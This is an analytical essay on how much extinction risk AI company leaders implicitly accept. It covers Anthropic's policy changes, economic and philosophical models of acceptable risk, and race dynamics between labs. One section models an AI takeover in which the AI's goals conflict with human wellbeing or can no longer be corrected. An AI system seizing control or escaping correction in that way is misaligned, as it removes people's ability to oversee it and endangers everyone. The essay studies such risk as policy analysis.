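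Anthropic then did more than its policy required. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that on 30 November the company announced a delay to its next training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

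Unlike its earlier offers to slow down, this delayed Anthropic in a close race. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old rate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. If models reached a dangerous level after six more generations, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks.

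Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore prepared to wait by itself for about a fifth as long as it thinks every company should. The difference is an unusually concrete measure of how much its caution depends on its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not object.

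### Whether the new policy accepts more risk

Anthropic defends the 2026 rewrite by saying that it replaced a promise the company might have been unable to keep with commitments it can meet, and that Anthropic now publishes the gap between its own precautions and what the industry needs. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it had an exception for reckless competitors, left the safeguards for the most advanced models undefined, and could be changed by Anthropic at any time. On this view, Anthropic was always going to continue if a careless rival was close behind, and the rewrite makes that explicit. Stelling and colleagues criticise the companies' frameworks as vague but credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their own frameworks.

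The argument against dropping the promise to pause is that a promise can influence behaviour even when it has exceptions. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to develop stronger safeguards, because teams had to treat them as conditions for a launch. It describes the goals that replaced those conditions as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it dropped the promise to pause partly because the later requirements might be impossible to meet alone. The change could also spread, because laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on frameworks like this one, according to GovAI.

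Both sides are partly right. The rewrite increased the risk that Anthropic's written policy allows, because the policy no longer requires the company to stop when it is in a close race with a careless competitor. Whether the rewrite also increased the risk Anthropic was willing to take is less clear. The company was more cautious in November than its policy required, which suggests that the risk it will actually accept could be well above or below what the policy allows. But Anthropic can abandon a voluntary delay more easily than one it has promised.

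In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that developers can make the risk very small through their choices, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

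Amodei's condition allows very high risk, because someone can believe that AI can be built safely and still expect the world to fail at it. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% could keep building under this condition, as long as he thought that better choices would have prevented the catastrophe. In June Amodei agreed that 25% was too high, but neither his condition nor his company's policy would require Anthropic to stop at that level.

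## Economic models of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Some economic models would justify taking a 25% risk of extinction. Since 2023, several researchers have calculated the highest extinction risk that a well-meaning decision-maker should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Their answers range from less than 0.01% to more than 97%, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable, how much AI would lengthen lives, and how much future generations matter. We can therefore work backwards from a risk that someone accepts to the assumptions that would justify it.

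The models share a basic structure. An imaginary benevolent planner chooses between a world that builds advanced AI and one that doesn't, a choice no single company has. The planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, counting death as zero, and picks the option with the higher total. Catastrophe in these models means that everyone dies, which is narrower than the outcome to which Amodei gave a 25% probability.

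### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but could kill everyone at any time while it runs. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction. A planner chooses *T*, the number of years to run it. If humanity survives, everyone keeps the higher consumption forever. For simplicity, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once.

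After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing, or utility, of someone who consumes *c*. The planner wants to make e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Running the AI slightly longer raises utility at a rate of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra dollar, but it also brings a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when

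*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about six in the United States. Jones takes a typical value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, and divides that yearly value by average consumption of about $40,000. Economists usually estimate such values from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death, the kind of trade-off Starr looked for in miners' wages.

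Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people are. The value of a year of life then rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from six to ten. Consumption must grow by a factor of e four times, which makes people about 55 times richer (2.72⁴ ≈ 55). At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 33% chance of human extinction for the chance to become that much richer.

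Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. At 2% a year, *g*/δ is only five, which is less than a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on. The cutoff is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year. Few people would claim to know the risk from AI precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

### Richer lives and longer lives

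Logarithmic utility makes extra wealth unusually attractive. Utility curvature, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value to them if γ is 1, the logarithmic case, and three-quarters if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

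At a γ of 2, the value of a year of life reaches ten after consumption has risen by only 57%. With the same growth and the same 1% yearly risk, the planner stops after four and a half years, by which point it has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At a γ of 3, it accepts a 2% chance.

In a second model, Jones assumes that AI could cause extinction only at the moment humanity starts using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Jones then asks what happens if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200, and if it immediately makes consumption unlimited. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in each case.

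| Utility curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because 10% growth soon brings people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds that conclusion "unappealing", and it is a good reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes what people want when their lives are at stake.

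The prospect of longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. As Jones puts it, deaths prevented by medicine are "in the same units" as deaths from extinction, so preventing them doesn't lose value as people get richer. A planner who would refuse a 5% extinction risk for wealth alone would accept a 29% risk if AI also doubled life expectancy.

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. At a γ of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the extinction risk worth taking for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the planner gives great weight to all the future people who would live longer. There would also be more of them, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer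 people die. To show that the result doesn't depend on endless population growth, he describes a world with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how the model treats population, even when assumptions about AI's danger and economic benefits stay the same. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely change birth rates too, and replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk is 52%. It falls to 36% if value rises only with the logarithm of population, and to 8% in a version even more averse to population risk.

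### Why a similar model can allow almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), uses the same family of utility functions and reaches a far stricter answer. It models AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner assume that the fastest growth requires an AI takeover, because the economy would grow more slowly if people kept making the important decisions. The planner can keep humans in control, with growth of 1.75% a year, or accept a takeover, after which either growth jumps to as much as 30% a year or everyone dies.

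They divide p(doom) into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (*p*₃), and, if they don't, that nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (*p*₄). Multiplying along the branches gives

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

To show how someone might arrive at an estimate in Amodei's range, they set the four probabilities at 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which gives about 20%. They stress that these inputs are their own, not his. In this example, the chance of doom if AI takes over is 65%, so a person with a moderate p(doom) could still think a takeover would probably be fatal.

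In the simplest case, extinction happens at the moment of takeover or never. If *W*₀ is total welfare under human control and *W*ₐ is total welfare after a successful takeover, the planner accepts a risk of up to 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, this limit is 45% for logarithmic utility, 0.28% for a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001% for a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner consider a curvature of 1.5 realistic. (One sentence in the April 2026 version mistakenly gives the limit for 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table it describes and the paper's concluding discussion both give 0.28%.)

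If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts a takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. If the danger instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts a takeover.

At the same curvature of 1.5, Jones's formula gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 10% when greater wealth is the only benefit, some 36 times the limit that Growiec and Prettner find. The gap arises mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a higher value on life as it already is than Jones does. Their growth assumptions don't explain it, because they expect much more growth than he does, which would raise their limit.

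Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for average consumption. It also puts people today at 99.5% of the highest wellbeing that any amount of wealth could give them. AI can add at most the remaining 0.5%, and ordinary growth would deliver some of that anyway, so almost no risk is worth taking. In Jones's version people are at 75% of the maximum, so AI could add much more. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model too, their planner would accept a risk of about 16%.

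Jones's value has better support, because it matches what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. The 0.28% limit is best understood as applying to someone who thinks more wealth could barely improve modern life.

There is still a reason to accept less risk than Jones's model allows. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse and that this could justify lower limits. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary argument that a population can replace individuals who die but cannot recover from extinction. They also suggest that logarithmic or flatter utility may describe the few people who will probably make the decision, who seem unusually willing to gamble.

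Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay for safety. They use logarithmic utility, because with greater curvature the planner would give up almost everything. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. Even for a 1% immediate risk followed by a 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

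Paying 87.5% is more feasible than it sounds because the economy would be growing by 30% a year. At that rate it grows eightfold in about seven years, so consumption would stay about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. The first years would still be terrible, since consumption would start at an eighth of today's level. The calculation also assumes that money can remove the risk completely. If safety researchers lack ideas or time, as some of the evidence from the companies suggests, a planner might be willing to pay that much but have no useful way to spend it.

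### Extinction risk as the risk of surgery

The simplest model in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only years of life, not wealth. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers what is good or bad for particular people, here those alive now, and gives no weight to people who might never exist. The choice is surprising because he became well known for arguing that the huge number of possible future lives makes preventing extinction extremely important.

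Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence could cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

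(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Refusing to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will probably die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine, everyone alive today will eventually die. On this view, refusing to build superintelligence is also dangerous, although the deaths would be spread over time.

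In Bostrom's fuller models, the planner can delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, but about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The planner should keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in risk is larger than the share of people who die that year but would have survived a launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay for various starting risks and rates of research progress. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. From a starting risk of 50%, with research removing a tenth each year, it is 9.4 years. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, the planner launches immediately even at a risk of 95%, but never launches at 99%.

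Discounting makes the planner more willing to wait, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. With a 3% yearly discount rate and no safety progress, the planner never launches at a starting risk of 50%. But if life after superintelligence is twice as good, the planner again launches immediately at that risk.

Bostrom also lets the value people place on each additional year fall as their lives get longer. This makes the planner somewhat more cautious, but he uses a curvature of only 0.26, a typical value in health economics. In the simple model, a person with that curvature would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. Bostrom writes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he thinks they might refuse even with a small bonus added. Refusing the plain coin flip is consistent with a curvature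 of 0.26, since the risk of death is 50%. Nobody has measured how people value an extra thousand years.

In Bostrom's most detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, and later slows down. The best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is much less reckless than the 97% figure suggests, although in many of these cases it includes speeding up development to reach the pause sooner. Bostrom also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire.

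### Future people, other treatments and unequal gains

The most common objection is that the models leave out future generations, whose loss is the main reason extinction is worse than ordinary death. Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that people care about these generations, and that a calculation limited to those now alive omits this concern. Bostrom says he is exploring only one perspective. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for having chosen to publish this analysis and leave the other perspective for later. He worries in particular that Bostrom's paper will strengthen Amodei's motivation to race ahead.

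Critics made similar points in an online discussion that Bostrom joined. One said that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that because Bostrom counts only expected years of life, his calculation gives a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same value as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would support that plan. The calculation treats the two as equal because it treats lives as interchangeable, though they differ in that the gamble gives everyone the same chance of survival.

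Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they were serving their existing citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. That is probably true, but as a critic answered, giving future people less weight is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. In the paper, Bostrom considers that people love their children and grandchildren, who can wait longer, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because younger people also love their parents and grandparents. His argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover descendants who haven't been born.

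Even a modest concern for future generations would greatly change the timing. One critic modified Bostrom's model so that the living give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 25% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under the original model, without discounting, is 2.8 years, with a risk at launch of about 19%. With the sacrifice, the wait can be 13 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. These are illustrative calculations from Bostrom's formula, not results he published.

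A second group of critics asks why superintelligence should be the only cure for ageing. Medicine might achieve it more slowly, perhaps with the help of weaker and safer AI, and some people hope that freezing the dead will allow later doctors to revive them. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. His paper includes a case in which death rates fall sharply before launch, and he gives the example of a world that could then accept a 50-year wait. But he considers progress in longevity medicine slow so far and public interest in freezing negligible. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. That likelihood matters much more for how long to wait than for the simple choice between launching now and never launching, where a 10% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence would lower the 97% limit only to about 87%.

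The third objection is that a high average gain may come from large gains to a few people. If only 3% of people got the treatment and everyone else lived as long as before, average remaining life would still double, to about 81 years. The simple formula would then allow a 50% risk of extinction, even though 97% of people would face that risk without gaining anything. Bostrom discusses how the best timing differs between groups, and argues that old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. That is plausible if they can get the benefits, but he leaves the wider question of who would share in them outside the scope of his paper.

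The models treat death as the worst outcome, but some critics also fear worse ones, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related criticism of the economic models, that a goal expressed only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after such AI arrives. These criticisms matter for Amodei's 25%, which may include a lasting dictatorship, an outcome that longer lives would make worse.

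### What someone who accepts 25% would have to believe

Applying these models to a leader who says there is a 25% chance of catastrophe means assuming that he means extinction, that building AI causes the whole risk, and that he wants what is best for everyone. The table shows which further assumptions would justify that risk, or the 10% at the bottom of Amodei's range. "Published" marks results that appear in the papers, and "illustration" marks calculations that use the papers' formulas but do not appear in them.

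| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Enough for 10%? | Enough for 25%? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 1.01 | 35% | Yes | Yes | Published, Jones |
| 10% growth, γ = 1.5 | 10% | Barely | No | Illustration, from Jones |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | No | No | Published, Jones |
| Unlimited consumption, γ = 1.5 | 17% | Yes | No | Illustration, from Jones |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | Yes | Yes | Published, Jones |
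| Unlimited consumption, more weight on the future, γ = 2 | 3.1% | No | No | Published, Jones |
| 30% growth, γ = 1.5, life already close to its best | 0.28% | No | No | Published, Growiec and Prettner |
| The same, but a year of life is worth six years' consumption | 16% | Yes | No | Illustration, from Growiec and Prettner |
| 20 more years for everyone alive, future people ignored | 33% | Yes | Yes | Published, Bostrom |

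Wealth alone is a poor justification for a 25% extinction risk. In Jones's second model with 10% growth, γ would have to be below about 1.11 to justify that risk, and even unlimited consumption would justify it only if γ were below 1.33. Both thresholds are lower than the 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner, and harsimony, take from evidence on how people behave. A 10% risk is easier to defend because it breaks even at a γ of about 1.5.

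The leader's own future consumption is an even weaker reason to accept the risk. With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, Jones's planner stops running the AI when people are 55 times richer than the average American is now. Someone who already consumes that much has reached that point before the AI starts. A very rich founder who accepts the risk must therefore be thinking of other people's gains, or of something that money can't already buy.

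Longer life could be that reason. If AI halved the death rate, as in Jones's example, the leader could justify a 25% risk at any curvature, even if extra wealth were worth nothing. The lower death rate cuts the planner's discount rate from 2% to 1.5% a year, which makes the whole future worth a third more, and a 25% risk exactly cancels that gain. In Bostrom's simpler calculation, the same risk breaks even if the average person's remaining life rises from 40 years to just over 53. Häggström describes Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI as a vision of a century of scientific progress in a decade. Someone who expects such progress could reasonably expect that gain in lifespan, so hopes for medicine explain a willingness to accept a 25% risk much better than hopes for growth do.

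Those hopes must be weighed against the value of everyone who might live later. Suppose that AI would double the remaining lives of people alive today but make no difference to later generations unless it killed everyone. Let *F* be the value of all later generations, measured in units of the remaining lives of people alive today. The leader should build if (1 − *x*) × (2 + *F*) is greater than 1 + *F*, so *x* must be below 1/(2 + *F*). To accept a 25% risk, he must value all later generations at no more than twice the remaining lives of people alive today (*F* = 2). If AI instead gave people alive today Bostrom's 1,400 years, the limit on *F* would be about 100. A person who expects humanity to last for thousands of generations, and gives each of them equal weight, could not accept 25% on either assumption.

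He could still accept it if he thought AI would greatly improve the lives of later generations as well, which is how Jones arrives at 91%. He could also accept it if he expected humanity to die out soon without AI, perhaps in a war fought with engineered diseases. Growiec and Prettner consider badly aligned AI far more dangerous than those other threats, which they note AI could make worse. If he thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway, he has less reason to protect its future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a constant yearly risk of extinction raises the rate at which a planner discounts future wellbeing, just as the individual death rate does.

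Whether Jones's planner would accept a 25% risk also depends on how many years it is spread over. Over ten years, the annual risk is well above the 1.7% at which the planner refuses to start the AI, even with logarithmic utility. If the risk is spread over thirty years instead, the same planner would run the AI for decades.

Finally, the leader has to explain why he wouldn't wait for a safer version. In Bostrom's model without discounting, launching at a 25% risk is best only if another year of safety research would remove less than about 7% of the remaining risk. At a 10% risk, the threshold is about 20%. Someone who expects safety research to progress faster than that should delay the launch, even if he cares only about people alive today and expects them to live for 1,400 years. He could still develop the system quickly, as Bostrom suggests, but only if he is prepared to stop before deploying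 it.

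## Leaders' reasons for continuing, and the argument that stopping alone would not help

The hope of medical advances could justify accepting a large risk, at least for someone who gives limited weight to future generations. AI leaders also argue that the danger would exist whether or not their companies took part. If they are right, a leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and keeps building is adding far less than 25 percentage points to that risk, and possibly nothing.

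### The reasons leaders give

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. His private motives are therefore hard to separate from the benefits he expects for everyone. Hassabis expects changes on a similar scale and, according to SmarterX, has called artificial general intelligence "much more akin to the discovery of electricity or fire".

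Amodei also thinks somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the method is so simple that such AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast". He expected authoritarian countries to continue even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

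Musk put the same idea more bluntly in June 2025, in remarks that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real, but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. Inevitability may explain why staying out would achieve nothing, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to join in. He came closer to explaining that when he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, this is the clearest statement by any of the four leaders that he is reconciled to a bad outcome.

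In explaining why he founded Anthropic, Amodei gives a third reason, that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders weren't serious enough about building AI carefully. They hoped to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety methods. To encourage this, he writes in his November 2026 essay, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

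Altman has recently talked more about how to build AI than about why. In September 2026 he called the risk of extinction "unacceptable" but said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at an estimate of 10%, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Two days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he thinks safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. If a company's leader thinks nobody can estimate a risk, calling it unacceptable does little to limit the company, because he has no obvious way to tell when the company should stop.

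Leaders rarely mention money and status, but these may matter too. An engineer who thinks his work barely changes the odds of disaster can earn a very large salary and the respect of important people in the meantime. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this explanation but says it is overdone. It gives more weight to wishful thinking and to a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risks.

### How much risk one company adds

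The arguments that AI is inevitable and that a company is safer than its rivals are both about counterfactual risk, *q*₁ − *q*₀, where *q*₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the company builds AI and *q*₀ is the probability if it stops while others continue. The difference can be negative, which would mean that the company lowers the risk by building.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 24% if a company keeps building (*q*₁) and 26% if it stops (*q*₀), because a less careful rival would take over its customers and staff. Building then lowers the risk by two percentage points. Even a leader unwilling to add any risk would build, so his decision to build is not evidence of how much risk he would tolerate. If the two figures were swapped, building would add two points. In both cases, a leader asked for his p(doom) would truthfully answer "about 25%".

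If the catastrophe were extinction, a difference of two percentage points in its probability would correspond to about 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. But nobody can estimate the probability with or without Anthropic that precisely, and Amodei's range, 10–25%, is 15 points wide. His belief that Anthropic lowers the risk has to come from a judgment about how Anthropic changes what other companies do, since it can't come from subtracting one estimate from the other.

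In a hypothetical case, five companies all reason this way. The risk is 25% if all five build, 26% if exactly one stops, and zero if they all stop. Each company takes the other four as given, calculates that its own work lowers the risk by one percentage point, and keeps building. The five calculated contributions add up to a reduction of five points, although together the companies have created a 25% risk.

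The companies' individual risks don't add up to the total because each company measures its effect assuming the other four are already building. By its own calculation, each accepts no added risk, even though the five together accept the whole 25%. Similarly, if five people push a car off a cliff and any four of them could have done it, no one person made the difference, but the group still caused the fall.

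The five-company case also suggests that a better question to ask a leader is whether he would stop if everyone else did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if neither did. The comparison fits profits, since a company gains customers by racing while its rivals wait. It doesn't fit survival, because if the other four companies have stopped, the fifth can bring the risk down to zero by stopping too.

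A leader who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe faces what game theorists call an assurance problem. He is willing to stop, but only if he is confident that the others will too. A leader who would keep building even if he were confident that the others would stop cannot blame them for the risk he takes.

### How competition reduces caution

The risk depends on how careful the builders are as well as who they are, and competition can make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a simple model in which several teams race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. Catastrophe then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's caution.

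A team values winning safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the stronger one leads by Δ. The weaker team can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by more than Δ, which means winning with a caution of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake whenever *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or

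*s* > Δ / *e*

With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a caution of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If both teams could agree to be fully cautious, the leader's expected value would double from 0.5 to 1, and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.5. Without an agreement, a leader that became more cautious would lose the race to a less cautious team.

Extra teams can make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, and with skill and caution both ranging from 0 to 1, the average risk in the model is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk also rises when teams know more about each other. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the average risk falls to 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

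These percentages come from arbitrary inputs, and real companies don't run a single race with one finish line. The direction of the effects is more informative. Caution is lowest when the leading teams are close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November 2026. In the model, sharing records of progress without an agreement could also make the race more dangerous. This complicates recent attempts at openness by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then Kaplan at Anthropic, who published their companies' records to help the industry agree on limits.

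Enmity matters most between countries. The Trump administration has rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of his January essay, objects that he ignores the "security dilemma", in which other countries see one country's defensive steps as aggression. If China's leaders conclude that America wants AI in order to dominate them, they have more reason to race. Amodei's fear of an authoritarian victory may still be justified, and a high *e* towards such a rival isn't necessarily a mistake, because a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. But acting on that fear can bring about the race that he gives as the reason Anthropic can't stop.

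### Whether a careful company really lowers the risk

The counterfactual argument is only as reliable as the estimate of *q*₀, and nobody can observe the world in which a company stopped. Critics think Anthropic's leaders overestimate how dangerous that world would be, because the leaders leave out how much the company's own progress drives its rivals. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces other companies to race too, as well as to copy its safety standards. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that a race to the top works best from the front, but that being in front "also accelerates the field".

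Even a little acceleration could cancel the benefit of being careful. In the earlier example, the risk was 24% with the company and 26% without it. Suppose the company's presence also brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and each extra year of safety research would remove a fifth of the risk. If the company stopped, the world would gain six months and *q*₀ would fall from 26% to about 23.3%. That is lower than the 24% risk with the company, so the company would be adding risk by continuing, despite its care.

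Amodei's view of delay makes this objection harder to dismiss. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were so simple that researchers could have learned little from them about controlling advanced ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, any speedup Anthropic has caused among its competitors has taken away valuable time for that work.

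A company's estimate of its effect on risk also depends on the date it measures from. Suppose the risk would have been 20% if the company had never existed, but its arrival sped up the race and raised the risk to 25%. Once the race has begun, the company can truthfully say that continuing adds no risk, because the risk would still be 25% if it stopped. Amodei makes the more demanding claim that the world is safer than if Anthropic had never existed. Musk's remark that AI is "happening whether I do it or not" does not help in judging how xAI's arrival affected the race.

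Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race very little. But the episode also suggests that one company's decision can matter a great deal, since a single OpenAI product set it off.

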